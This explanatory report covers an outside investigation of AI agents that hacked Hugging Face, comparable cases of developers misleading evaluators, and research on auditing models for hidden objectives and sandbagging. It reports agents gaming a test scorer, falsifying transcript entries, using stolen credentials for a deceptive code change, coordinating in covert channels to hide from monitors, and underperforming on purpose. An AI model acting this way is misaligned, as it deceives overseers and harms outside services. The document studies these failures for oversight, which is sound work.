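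All seven questions concern the agents or their test rather than OpenAI's decisions. OpenAI discloses in its own technical report that an alert on June 27 led its staff to agents using an improvised message board, and that on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. June 27 falls within the dates OpenAI set for the investigation, but the scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and of its own inquiry. The investigators also agreed not to examine whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, how training had produced the behaviour, or whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances.

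OpenAI set the dates as June 26 to July 13. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives July 7 to July 13, which is nearly right in practice because almost everything the investigators read came from that week. OpenAI said it chose the end date because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place then, and Hugging Face's account and the transcripts both support this. OpenAI said it chose the start date because a model first gained administrator access to one of its internal servers that day, but the investigators could not check this. OpenAI also said that agents had been leaving each other messages since May.

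The investigators could not query the main model and could only read what it had done in July. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on this model, an unreleased research model that OpenAI calls HPIM, for "highly-persistent internal model". OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident, and said its own researchers couldn't use it either. That may have been a sensible precaution, but it ruled out some of the most informative experiments. With access to the model, the investigators could, for example, have given it the same task in a solvable form and counted how often it still tried to cheat.

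The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wanted outside experts to be able to run the models involved in such incidents and analyse their training data. In this case, they could run only GPT-5.6 Sol, which powered roughly 5% of the agents, and could not examine the question of training.

### How the evidence grew

OpenAI originally planned a single two-day visit. The investigators' main records were transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and raw written reasoning, and a message board that the agents had built without permission. The board contained more than 70,000 messages and files, split into about 1.2 million entries.

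| Visit | Transcripts | Message board entries | Share of relevant agent activity in the transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 29–31 | About 80, then about 285 | About 150,000, then 1.2 million | Unknown |
| August 5–6 | About 285 | 1.2 million | About 30%, as later tests showed |
| August 15–16 | About 1,300 | 1.2 million | A little over 90% |

On the first visit, OpenAI initially gave the investigators about 80 transcripts that it had selected. It added about 200 when they asked for more, and they received the full message board late on the last day. They wrote in their first draft that they could not draw confident conclusions, partly because they did not know how OpenAI had assembled the data.

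On the second visit, the outsiders learned that OpenAI had searched for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face or of the vulnerabilities that the agents had used. This is a natural way for a security team to find intruders, but it gives a poor picture of what the whole group of agents was doing. An agent that spent days organising others without accessing Hugging Face might not appear in the results.

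The investigators then checked whether the transcripts were complete by drawing 100 messages at random from the board and looking for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could find the author of only three of those. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages and could trace a quarter of them. Allowing for some missed matches, this suggested that the 285 transcripts held about 30% of the activity.

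For the third visit, OpenAI ran a much simpler search for any agent that had used the main message board during the week of the attack. It found 1,196 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. In a sample of 100 messages, the investigators identified the author or likely author of 99. They concluded that their transcripts covered the agents behind "well over 95%" of the board's activity. That slightly overstates what the sample shows, since one failure in 100 is compatible with a true gap of about 5%, but the improvement on 30% is clear. They could read a smaller share of the activity, a little over 90%, because many transcripts had pieces missing.

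With the fuller data, the investigators also corrected a misreading. The word "PHASEONE" kept appearing in the agents' messages and reasoning, and they had taken it for a stage of some joint project. On the third visit they learned that it was an agent's name. It usually referred to an agent that had sent hundreds of assignments to others and organised much of the work on cheating.

Reading the 285 transcripts more carefully might not have fixed this. As far as anyone knows, they were genuine, but an incomplete set of genuine records can still look coherent. The investigators could measure the gap only because the agents had left two sets of traces and OpenAI had handed over both. Even then, the test could not detect an agent that never posted on the main board. The agents also had other channels, including some outside OpenAI's systems. OpenAI estimated that the main board held at least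 95% of the unauthorised messages that passed through the same server. The investigators found this figure plausible but did not check it carefully.

The investigators also had no power to demand the missing transcripts. On August 3 they proposed that OpenAI provide broader data, but said they would go ahead without it if they could describe the gap. OpenAI chose to go ahead without it, saying it would need substantial extra time to assemble everything. It supplied the larger set only after the investigators had measured how much was missing and written this into their second draft. OpenAI may not have wanted that caveat published, or it may have just needed two more weeks. If it had not invited the investigators back, the public would have received a report that disclosed the gap but was based on less than a third of the activity.

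### Records that the agents had altered

The agents themselves had altered some of the records. An auditor who relies on a company's logs usually worries instead that the company might have edited them. OpenAI attested that it had not redacted the transcripts, and the investigators saw no sign that it had.

Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, in which an agent appeared to run one command while the computer did something else. The agents were trying to deceive the automated scorer that would grade their test, and the investigators found little sign that the agents had human readers in mind. But the investigators had to rely on the same transcripts. All the falsified entries they found were small experiments and easy to recognise.

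The 7% figure is best read as a minimum, because the search that produced it missed some cases the investigators knew about from other evidence, and successful tampering may leave nothing to find. The investigators argue that agents capable of hiding large alterations would probably have left some half-successful attempts, and they saw none. This is a fairly good reason to think the transcripts are mostly sound. But an earlier search for deception had missed the falsified entries entirely, and the investigators learned of them only on the third visit.

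The message board raised a similar problem. By July 19, agents had gained enough control over the underlying system to make editing or deleting messages relatively feasible, and OpenAI did not copy the board until July 20. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had changed or deleted messages, since they had little reason to and every attempt visible in the transcripts had failed. But the transcripts from those last days fell outside the agreed dates, so the investigators could not check for later attempts. The end date limited how well they could verify evidence from within the permitted period, as well as what they could learn about events afterwards.

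### Letting an AI read the transcripts

Most of the transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens, so three people could not read them in six days. The investigators gave most of the work to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which searched the transcripts, classified what they found and wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. People then checked selected passages. OpenAI raised the agents' processing limit from 40 million tokens a minute on the first visit to 400 million on the third.

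The AI analysts made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time. One left a large amount of data out of a figure, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. There was also a conflict of interest, because GPT-5.6 Sol had powered some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

The investigators found that the AI analyst often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change, with a harmless-looking description, to a private Hugging Face code repository. The analyst did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second AI analyst, asked to review the case, suggested that the first might have overstated the concern, because the other agents on the message board had approved the change.

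In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, Cotra says the team doesn't believe that the model deceived them but cannot confirm that it didn't. Greenblatt half-jokingly called the work a "slop-vestigation". Albergotti (2026), in *Humans can’t fight AI with AI*, treats the episode as a real-world test of the idea that people could use AI to counter a rogue AI, and concludes that it "came up short". That conclusion seems too harsh given the evidence so far. The investigators say they could not have done comparable work in the time available without AI, and the faults they documented are carelessness and excessive charity rather than lying.

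These faults affect some findings more than others. The message count comes from fixed text-matching rules, which someone else with the data could rerun. Hugging Face has its own evidence that the attack took place. The finding that agents very rarely reasoned about hiding from humans depends heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol having noticed such reasoning and reported it fairly, so an analyst that is too generous to other agents would distort that finding most. An unrelated model could give a second opinion on a sample of transcripts, and an open-weight one could run on OpenAI's premises without sending any secrets to a competitor.

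### Was it worth doing on these terms?

The outsiders learned things that OpenAI's own account conveyed poorly or not at all. In its introduction, OpenAI describes the intrusion as a by-product of models trying to solve their tests. Wijk and colleagues found that most of the agents already had a way to produce the answers and were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. In a sample of 100 agents that joined the attack at its peak, this was the main motive for about 60, while about 30 were mainly after solutions or other agents' transcripts. The exact split is uncertain because an AI analyst also made this classification, and the investigators had no time to check it carefully. They could hardly have learned the motive from Hugging Face's logs, because it appears in the agents' reasoning, which only OpenAI had.

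The outsiders' report astonished the blogger thezvi (2026). He wrote in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* that OpenAI's report mostly confirmed what people already knew and left the most important questions unanswered.

Several critics still thought the terms were too restrictive. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that the policy researcher Peter Wildeford compared the exercise to a plane crash investigation in which someone has already destroyed the wreckage and investigators have days to read thousands of pages of logs. His complaint about time is fair, but the wreckage comparison goes too far, since OpenAI says it encrypted the model rather than deleting it, and it provided the transcripts. Greg Casar, a member of Congress, wrote to OpenAI that he was "deeply concerned about the limited scope".

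Events soon strengthened the objection about scope. In early September, independent researchers known as the Nightingale collective reported that AI agents had made more than 15,000 edits to a largely dormant German programming wiki. The agents had used it for about two months to share tips on cheating and on hiding from human monitors. About half of the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI. OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters had reported it, according to Nolan, and argued that the industry has no standard for disclosing such events. A later CBS News report, *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior*, covers further disclosures by the company.

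The investigators had agreed not to examine, among other questions, whether the July attack was part of a wider pattern. OpenAI researchers had told them that the company's models had tended to set up improvised message boards since at least May, but the investigators could not follow this up. The Nightingale researchers needed nobody's permission because the wiki's edit history was public. But they could not read the agents' private reasoning, and had to infer OpenAI's involvement from account names and from visits to the site by people or systems linked to the company.

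*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) calls the METR and Redwood work the sole external investigation of the breach. OpenAI also engaged other outsiders, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate key findings, but they worked as its own advisers. The public's independent account therefore rests largely on three people whom OpenAI invited and whose report it could redact. For example, OpenAI limited the public report to thirty direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning, while the private version had more than a hundred. OpenAI also commented on several drafts, but the investigators did not see OpenAI's report before both came out on August 26.

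David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, raised with Nolan the familiar worry about METR's dependence on access, and the investigators largely agree. They write that they were aware a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents, and that this affected judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their substantive claims, and they praise OpenAI for answering questions openly and sharing more data than it had first offered. This disclosure is useful, but they don't identify the judgement calls, so readers can't tell which passages would have been more critical if METR hadn't needed future access.

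Krueger would prefer dozens of investigators with no relationship to protect and as much time and access as they need. OpenAI said it made its redactions mainly to protect intellectual property. Heidy Khlaaf, who left OpenAI in 2021 and is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research non-profit, doubts that this concern has to prevent outside access. In the institute's *After OpenAI’s Bots Went Rogue, Watchdogs Were Kept on a Short Leash*, she points out that nuclear and aircraft companies also care about their intellectual property, but outside assessors still get access to their systems.

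## How could a developer shape the result without being noticed?

The investigators of the Hugging Face intrusion could tell most of the transcripts were missing because they could compare them with the agents' message board. Most evaluators have only one set of evidence, and it comes from the developer. A developer could change that evidence, either to get a better result or by mistake, in ways an evaluator would struggle to notice.

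Such a change can damage model identity (the evaluator gets another version), integrity (someone or something alters the answers or logs) or completeness (the developer leaves something out). A developer can also influence the test conditions without changing the model or the records: how long the evaluator has, how many requests it can send, which filters are running, how well the model is set up for the task, and which questions it gets. These influences are easy to overlook because nothing the evaluator receives is false. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 2% of attempts. An evaluator with time for 200 attempts has a 98% chance of seeing at least one success. If a rate limit allows only 20, the chance falls to 33%, and the evaluator will probably report that the model never succeeded.

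Any of these can happen through deliberate manipulation, a favourable choice that the rules openly permit, or honest error. The best-documented examples come mostly from outside AI.

### Cars that recognised the test

In 2006 Volkswagen's engineers began designing a diesel engine for stricter American limits on nitrogen oxides (NOx). According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, they realised they could not meet the limits and still attract enough buyers, and decided to cheat. In American emissions tests, cars follow published driving patterns on rollers. Volkswagen's software recognised those patterns and turned the emissions controls fully on. In normal driving it cut them back, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted NOx.

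Regulators tested the right cars, but in a mode that drivers hardly ever used, so this was a failure of identity even though nobody swapped a vehicle. Volkswagen sold about 590,000 of these cars in the United States, starting with 2009 models. Spot checks by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) in its own laboratory did not reveal the problem.

It came out because engineers at West Virginia University tested cars on the road. For *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014) fitted portable equipment to three diesel cars and drove them through Californian cities, hills and motorways. One car emitted 15 to 35 times the NOx limit and another 5 to 20 times, though both had emitted about half the limit or less in a state laboratory. The third met the limit on the road except in the hills.

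For more than 18 months, Volkswagen gave regulators test results, data and presentations that pointed to innocent mechanical faults. It had also improved the software's ability to recognise a test, and told regulators and customers that the update was a fix for durability and emissions. It did not admit the truth until September 2015, after the EPA and the California Air Resources Board had demanded an explanation, according to the board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*.

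An AI developer could recognise a test more easily than Volkswagen could, because it usually issues the evaluator's API key. Volkswagen's engineers deliberately programmed cars to recognise tests, but a language model may learn to recognise them and behave differently without anyone intending it. This can mislead the developer as well as the evaluator.

### Ghost cars

Uber's software identified the inspectors themselves. The ride-hailing company entered Portland, Oregon, in December 2014 without permits, and city officers used its app to try to catch its drivers. Fortune (2017) describes how Uber identified officials in new markets by watching how they used the app and tracing their credit cards. A tool called Greyball then showed them a fake version of the app, with "ghost cars" that did not exist.

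One Portland officer hailed four cars outside a concert hall within half an hour, and each driver cancelled. The city included this in a court filing, but the officer couldn't have known why they cancelled. Four cancellations on a Friday evening are a little suspicious, but a shortage of drivers could also cause them.

The reason emerged more than two years later in The New York Times' *How Uber Deceives the Authorities Worldwide* (2017), which drew on descriptions of the program from current and former Uber employees. Portland then investigated, and the Portland Bureau of Transportation's *Greyball Audit Report* (2017) found that Uber had tagged 17 accounts, 16 of which the city traced to government officials, and had blocked 29 ride requests in two weeks. These numbers came from Uber, which had supplied only part of what the city asked for.

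The bureau also checked whether Uber had continued the practice after it received a permit in April 2015. Its officers had hailed some drivers through the app and had walked up to others at the airport, where the app could not affect which drivers they inspected. If Uber had been sending its best drivers to officers it recognised, drivers hailed through the app should have done better in the checks, but the two groups did not differ markedly. The bureau still warned that it is "inherently difficult to prove a negative". Of the 17 other agencies that answered its survey, seven had suspected a tool like Greyball but only four said they had evidence.

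Greyball damaged integrity, because the app gave officials false answers about a service that existed. A very small number of false answers may be enough to change the result of a statistical audit. For example, a regulator might ask a bank's model about 400 loan applicants, 200 from each of two groups, and fail the bank if the approval rates differ by more than a set amount. Changing one answer moves one group's rate by half a percentage point. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) shows that a bank over the limit by one percentage point needs to change only two answers. A regulator that already knew the true answers to five of the questions would have about one chance in forty of catching at least one of the changes.

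### Half the users were missing

Facebook gave Social Science One, a partnership meant to let academics study misinformation, data on how people interacted with links on its site. The data left out about half of its American users, those who had not engaged with political pages enough to reveal a leaning. The omission was probably innocent, but *Facebook sent flawed data to misinformation researchers* (Alba, 2021) reports that researchers used the data for two years in numerous studies. Slashdot's *Facebook Admits It Sent Misinformation Researchers Flawed Data* reports that at least 110 researchers had received it.

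Feinberg reports that Fabio Giglietto, of the University of Urbino, discovered the gap by comparing the data with figures Facebook had published about its most popular content. The others had not noticed it from the dataset alone.

Facebook said that it had excluded these users by accident. One research team had published a study using the data a few weeks before the announcement, and Facebook invited the team to find out how much the error mattered. The *Addendum to: Research note: Examining potential bias in large-scale censored data* reports that the error had exaggerated the share of clicks that went to fake news, which made Facebook look worse. This gives Facebook's explanation some support beyond its own word, since a company trying to fool academics would presumably have picked an error that helped it.

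Other studies of social media have had similar trouble. Godinot and colleagues cite work by other academics showing that Facebook changed its feed algorithm without notice during a study of polarization around the 2020 US election, and that data from research interfaces such as TikTok's did not reflect what users saw. The Facebook change is a problem of identity, since a finding about the feed during those months may not hold at other times. The TikTok errors are a problem of integrity.

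Meta, Facebook's parent company, also runs a public library of advertisements, which regulators can search for scams. Godinot and colleagues cite a 2025 Reuters report that Meta tracked the keywords and celebrity names Japanese regulators were searching for, then repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted the scam ads that came up. The regulators wanted scam ads deleted, but the clean search results would also have led them to think better of the ads they had not searched for, and Meta avoided the expense of checking its advertisers systematically. An AI developer could do something similar, even with good intentions, by fixing each jailbreak that an evaluator reports without fixing the underlying weakness.

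### Twenty-seven versions of one model

LMArena, formerly called Chatbot Arena, ranks AI models by showing people two anonymous answers and asking which is better. In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model with downloadable weights, and advertised its second place on this leaderboard. The Verge pointed out (in a report copied in the AI Incident Database) that, according to the fine print, Meta had entered an "experimental chat version" tuned for conversation, not the model people could download. TechEdt's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* reports that the downloadable model came 32nd when LMArena tested it.

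LMArena complained that Meta should have made the customisation clearer, in a statement quoted by Willison (2025). But Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* acknowledges that the rules did not expressly forbid customised versions and that the entry's name included the word "Experimental". The Decoder reports that Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

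The substitution came out within days because Meta had disclosed it, however quietly, and anyone could run the released weights. An outsider who suspected the same thing of a closed model would find it much harder to confirm.

Meta had also tested at least 27 private variants on the main leaderboard before the release. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found them by collecting thousands of random match-ups from the site, along with the anonymous models' answers when asked what they were. LMArena gives the results of private tests only to the company concerned, so a company can test many variants and publish only the best score, without readers knowing about the others.

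Picking the best score inflates it even if all the variants are equally good, because every score includes some luck and the highest of many probably includes a lot. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model, which scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that this is ordinary statistical noise, since each score had a margin of roughly 20 points either way. That is right, but ordinary noise is enough for the strategy to work. With 27 identical variants and that much noise, the best one would score about 20 points above its true level on average.

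LMArena estimates a smaller boost, about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and says it fades as new votes come in. It also objects that the larger gains in Singh and colleagues' simulation depend on an arbitrary assumption about how much the variants differ. The objection seems fair. The paper's own figures are inconsistent, with a gain of about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another.

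LMArena thinks private testing is good if it helps a company find the best of several variants that really do differ. That works if the company releases the model it found, but Meta advertised the score of a version that the public did not get.

The two sides also dispute whether the practice was secret. Singh and colleagues call it an undisclosed policy that favoured a few large providers. Several of these researchers work at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard. LMArena replies that it has published rules on testing unreleased models since March 2024, and that any provider could submit as many variants as its capacity allowed. Its May 2025 policy (LMArena, 2025) explicitly allows multiple variants and treats a score as provisional if more than ten were being tested at once.

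In a test for dangerous skills, the developer would usually want a low score. A company could privately measure a dozen candidate versions and send the evaluator the one that did worst at hacking. If it then released that version, the low score would partly reflect a safer model and partly luck, and an evaluator who had seen only one version could not tell how much was due to each.

### Accident, choice or deceit?

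The evaluator's difficulty is that the same observation can have several causes. The examples below are imaginary, but none is far-fetched.

| What the evaluator notices | If it is deliberate | If it is a permitted choice | If it is an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model does worse than expected (identity) | The developer has supplied a weaker version | The agreement covers an earlier version | Someone has connected the wrong version |
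| The written reasoning is oddly short (integrity) | Staff have removed awkward passages | The agreement provides for summaries | The logging software cuts off long entries |
| There are no incident reports for May (completeness) | Staff have held them back | The agreed period starts in June | Nobody recorded the incidents |
| Half of the long tasks fail to finish (conditions) | The developer has tightened the limits for the test | Ordinary customer limits apply | The servers are overloaded |

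An evaluator can ask which explanation is right, but the answer comes from the developer. Volkswagen's regulators had laboratories, legal powers and increasingly specific questions, and it still took them over 18 months to get past the company's technical excuses. Technical explanations are often true, which is partly why false ones are believed. Thompson and colleagues suggested that the cleaning cycle of the worst car's soot filter could innocently explain some of its extra NOx.

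The evidence that distinguishes deceit from error is usually in meetings and messages rather than in test results. American prosecutors could describe the meeting at which a Volkswagen manager authorised the cheating software because they had a criminal investigation to draw on, and even then Volkswagen had destroyed some of the documents. An evaluator with an API key has no comparable investigative powers.

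Honest errors could also tilt a developer's record of evaluations in its favour. Its staff have a strong reason to track down a mistake before publication if it makes a model look dangerous, but they may not notice one that makes the model look safe. The Facebook case is a partial counterexample, since an error that made the company look worse survived for two years, apparently because nobody there was checking.

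### Has this happened to a safety evaluator?

None of these cases involved a safety evaluation of a frontier AI model. The LMArena dispute is the closest, but that leaderboard measures which answers people like, and Meta was trying to look good rather than safe. The cases also don't show an AI developer deliberately deceiving a safety evaluator. OpenAI first gave the Hugging Face investigators less than a third of the relevant activity, but its choice of search terms is enough to explain the omission.

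The small number of known cases is only mildly reassuring. If Brundage and colleagues are right that current audits can't detect intentional concealment, we would know of few cases whether or not developers were concealing things. Volkswagen's cars passed their emissions tests for years, and for most of that time observers had no evidence of cheating.

Favourable conditions are much better documented. Outsiders had one week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, OpenAI chose the malicious queries for the UK AISI's test of its safeguards, and Anthropic dropped a planned check on how it divides its computing power. Brundage and colleagues say that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use non-public information, usually under contracts that the public cannot read. There may be good reasons for each of these decisions, but they can affect a result as much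 as a lie would. They are probably a more common problem than lying, because they carry little risk for the company and don't require anyone to behave badly.

### What would deter a developer?

Liability can be severe. Volkswagen agreed to pay $4.3 billion in penalties, and the Los Angeles Times (2017) put the total cost of the scandal at about $21 billion. Prosecutors also charged six executives and employees. But Volkswagen needed a government certificate to sell each car, and American law specifically prohibited what it did. Fortune (2017) reports that Portland imposed no penalties on Uber over Greyball. The city added an explicit ban on blocking its officials to its ride-hailing rules in April 2015, four months after Uber blocked them. A developer that misleads an evaluator it invited voluntarily may be legally closer to Uber than to Volkswagen.

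Reputation probably matters more to AI companies that market themselves as careful. Exposure does get a reaction. Within a week of the newspaper report, Uber said it would stop using Greyball against officials. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, "basically lost confidence in everyone who was involved" with Llama 4, according to LeCun's account in Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*. But the threat to a company's reputation is weak beforehand if the company is unlikely to be caught.

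Employees make detection more likely, since a false statement to an evaluator often requires several people to stay silent. Employees exposed Uber's Greyball. They were a weaker safeguard at Volkswagen, where the conspiracy lasted nearly ten years and continued even after colleagues argued about the project at a meeting. An evaluator also cannot count on a company's lawyers to object, since Uber's general counsel had approved Greyball. And employees have nothing to report if the developer only offers a short test window that the contract allows.

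Later public use is a good check on some kinds of deception by a developer. If an evaluator reports that a model can't do something, many users will soon be able to prove otherwise, so a developer that had supplied a much weaker version would be taking a serious risk. But hundreds of thousands of people drove Volkswagen's diesels for years without noticing the excess NOx, which drivers can't see. Users of an AI model would be similarly unlikely to notice that it deceives people slightly more often than the evaluator found, and they can't try the models that a company keeps for internal use. If the evaluator underestimated a dangerous skill, the public may discover the error when someone uses the model to do harm.

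## How much does deeper access improve an audit?

Many ways of misleading an evaluator work because the evaluator sees only answers, so an obvious remedy is to let evaluators see more. Casper and colleagues made an influential case for this in 2024, mostly by surveying existing techniques. Later experiments only partly support it.

They argue that querying a model can reveal a fault but can't rule one out. They think white-box access can supply some of the missing evidence. For example, a model might slant its answers to suit a user's politics. An auditor with only API access can pose as a conservative and then as a liberal and compare the replies, but finding no difference on a hundred questions proves little about the next one. An auditor who can read the activations can train classifiers to predict the user's politics from them. If every such classifier fails, the model probably has no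 internal representation of the user's politics to act on. The example seems optimistic, because a capable model will almost certainly represent something the user has just told it, and may do so without acting on it.

The practical advantages of white-box access are easier to defend. It lets an auditor test a model separately from the filters around it, and so learn whether a refusal comes from the model or from a filter that the company might later remove. The auditor can also alter the model's activations, which can set off a hidden behaviour without anyone guessing the phrase that normally triggers it. Black-box testing also benefits from white-box work, since some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were prompts that researchers had optimised on open-weight models and then tried on the closed ones.

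Outside-the-box access helps an auditor decide where to look. An auditor who has seen the developer's test results can spend a short testing period on what the developer didn't test, and one who knows how the developer tried to fix a flaw can look for gaps in the fix. Searches of widely used training datasets have found child-abuse material that earlier checks missed.

None of this shows how much an audit improves with deeper access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* also does not settle when an auditor needs more than black-box access.

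### Finding a planted objective

Marks and colleagues studied this question through a game in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). Developers train language models partly with a reward model, a second model that scores their answers. Reward models have biases, and a language model can learn to exploit them instead of being useful. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, one team trained a model to exploit these biases and not to reveal that objective. Other teams, who did not know the objective, then had to find it.

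Because the biases were fictional, an outsider could not detect them from the model's answers alone, according to *Split Personality Training* (2026). Suppose one fictional bias was that reward models like answers that end with a proverb. A model that kept adding proverbs would seem a little quaint, but its answers would not show that it was adding them to get a higher score. *Split Personality Training* also reports that a public replica of the model, when asked a set of probing questions, admitted to exploiting the biases 0% of the time.

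Three of the four teams found the objective, using some combination of behavioural tests, tools for interpreting activations, and the training data available to them. The fourth team had only API access and failed. The DeepMind paper says that success relied heavily on samples of the training data, which count as outside-the-box rather than white-box access. The fourth team had neither the weights nor the data, so the game doesn't show how much each one helped.

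One failure is also weak evidence that access matters. Even if access made no difference and one of the four teams was bound to fail, there was a one-in-four chance that it would be the API team. The game does show that auditors with deep access can uncover an objective that a model has learned to hide. But it involved one model, and the same people can't play again once they know the answer.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) made the game repeatable by using an AI model, Claude Haiku 4.5, as the investigator. The study used 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model. Each version had one of 14 planted behaviours, such as secretly favouring Russia's interests or inventing citations, and was trained not to admit to it. The investigator examined each version 16 times with each set of tools, and succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right.

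With ordinary chat, the AI auditor succeeded 35.5% of the time. The most useful addition, a black-box tool, raised this to 58%. With this tool, a helper model wrote the openings of many texts, and the audited model continued them as plain text, outside its usual role as an assistant. White-box tools did less well. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but lowered it by three or four percentage points on models with the stronger of two kinds of training against confession.

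Part of the problem was that the investigator did not always follow up on what its tools found. One model cheated on programming problems by writing code that worked only on the test cases. A white-box tool surfaced internal features related to competitive programming, but the investigator kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. A stronger investigator might make better use of the same evidence. The best-performing tool also requires more access than a customer gets through a chat window, because the developer has to let the evaluator bypass the chat format.

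Models with planted behaviours may not be a fair test of auditing tools. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that training a model narrowly on one behaviour can leave traces that make it unusually easy to audit. Conversely, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that careless training damages the model and can make a tool look worse than it is. They took 80 models with hidden decision rules, for example about whether to buy a car, and retrained them with a gentler method. One of the tools they tried, the logit lens, which reads a model's half-formed answer from its middle layers, improved most on the models whose general abilities recovered most. These models have only about two billion parameters, so the results are not a sound basis for correcting AuditBench's scores, but they do suggest that its ranking of tools might change on a model whose faults were not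 planted.

### What fine-tuning brings out

Fine-tuning has the clearest benefit in these experiments. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) studied sandbagging, which is when a model hides its abilities during tests. The researchers came from the UK AI Security Institute, the non-profit FAR.AI and Anthropic. One team prepared five models, two of which did worse on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three did not sandbag, but some were given odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to confuse the auditors.

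The auditors first had 160 person-hours to prompt the models, read transcripts and run probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's activations. Even with access to the activations, they classified only one of the five models correctly, when coin tosses would get about half right on average. They flagged all three harmless models and missed one of the sandbaggers, which had learned to imitate a weaker model's answers so well that its transcripts looked natural. The probes correctly pointed to one sandbagger but also raised false alarms over the odd habits.

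The auditors then got another 80 hours and permission to train the models. Training on a single correct answer from the relevant test restored both sandbaggers to full performance. The DeepMind paper explains that supervised fine-tuning like this is hard to resist because it pushes the model directly towards the right answer, so a sandbagger would have to withstand changes to its own weights. In reinforcement learning, developers reward whichever of the model's attempts work, so a sandbagger can avoid improving by never trying its best.

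The auditors still classified only two of the five models correctly, because the harmless models sometimes improved as well. This matters a lot to someone who wants to know whether a model was hiding something, but much less in a test for dangerous skills, where the evaluator mainly wants to know the most the model can do. If a model's hacking score rises from 20% to 60% after one example, the evaluator should report 60%, whatever the reason for the earlier score.

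The example had to come from the same test, since training on other tests, or training the model not to refuse, did not reliably work. Someone also has to know the right answer. Taylor and colleagues took theirs from a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.1, but an evaluator of the strongest model has no stronger one to use. Experts would have to write the examples, and in biology that could mean writing dangerous instructions and uploading them to a service whose filters are meant to block them. Taylor and colleagues add that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that sandbag on their own, and that all their tests had clear right answers.

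### Trading access for data

The auditing games could not show how much an auditor could make up for poor access with more data or computing power. Goyal and colleagues studied this in three simulated audits. In each, they trained probes to do the auditor's job and varied the probes' access, number of queries and size.

The first audit measured fairness. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers that each make a yes-or-no prediction from five numbers, and the probe had to estimate how far apart the average predictions were for two groups of people. Going from 4 queries to 100 reduced the typical error by 0.04 to 0.10 if the probe was reasonably large. Seeing the classifier's internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap depends only on the classifier's outputs, which an auditor can measure without internal access.

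For the other two audits, Goyal and colleagues scored the probes by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Each probe gives every reply a suspicion score, and AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen lie scores higher than a randomly chosen honest reply. Random scores would give an AUROC of 0.50, and a probe that ranks every lie above every honest reply gets 1.

In the manipulation audit, a developer received a query and sometimes returned the model's response to a different input, much as a bank might do to pass a fairness check. Goyal and colleagues chose substitute inputs that were similar to the original but produced the opposite prediction. A probe given only final predictions had an AUROC of about 0.50 however many queries it had, because a yes or no doesn't show which input produced it. Adding the raw score behind the prediction raised AUROC by 0.08 on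 average. Hidden layers are the stages of calculation between a model's input and its output, and adding the one nearest the output raised AUROC by another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the layer nearest the input added 0.05, probably because it keeps more information about what the model received. With all these additions, the average AUROC was about 0.69, which is far from reliable, though the average includes auditors with very little data.

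The lie-detection audit used real language models, four open-weight ones with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Each judged whether statements were true or false, sometimes under instructions to deceive. The averages across models show what access was worth:

| Labelled transcripts | AUROC without hidden layers | AUROC with one hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | About 0.73 | 0.92 |
| 3,000 | 0.90 | 0.98 |

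An auditor with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer did slightly better than an auditor with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers (0.92 versus 0.90). The first auditor also had much less labeling to do, since somebody has to establish which replies are lies before the probe can learn from them. Larger probes helped little.

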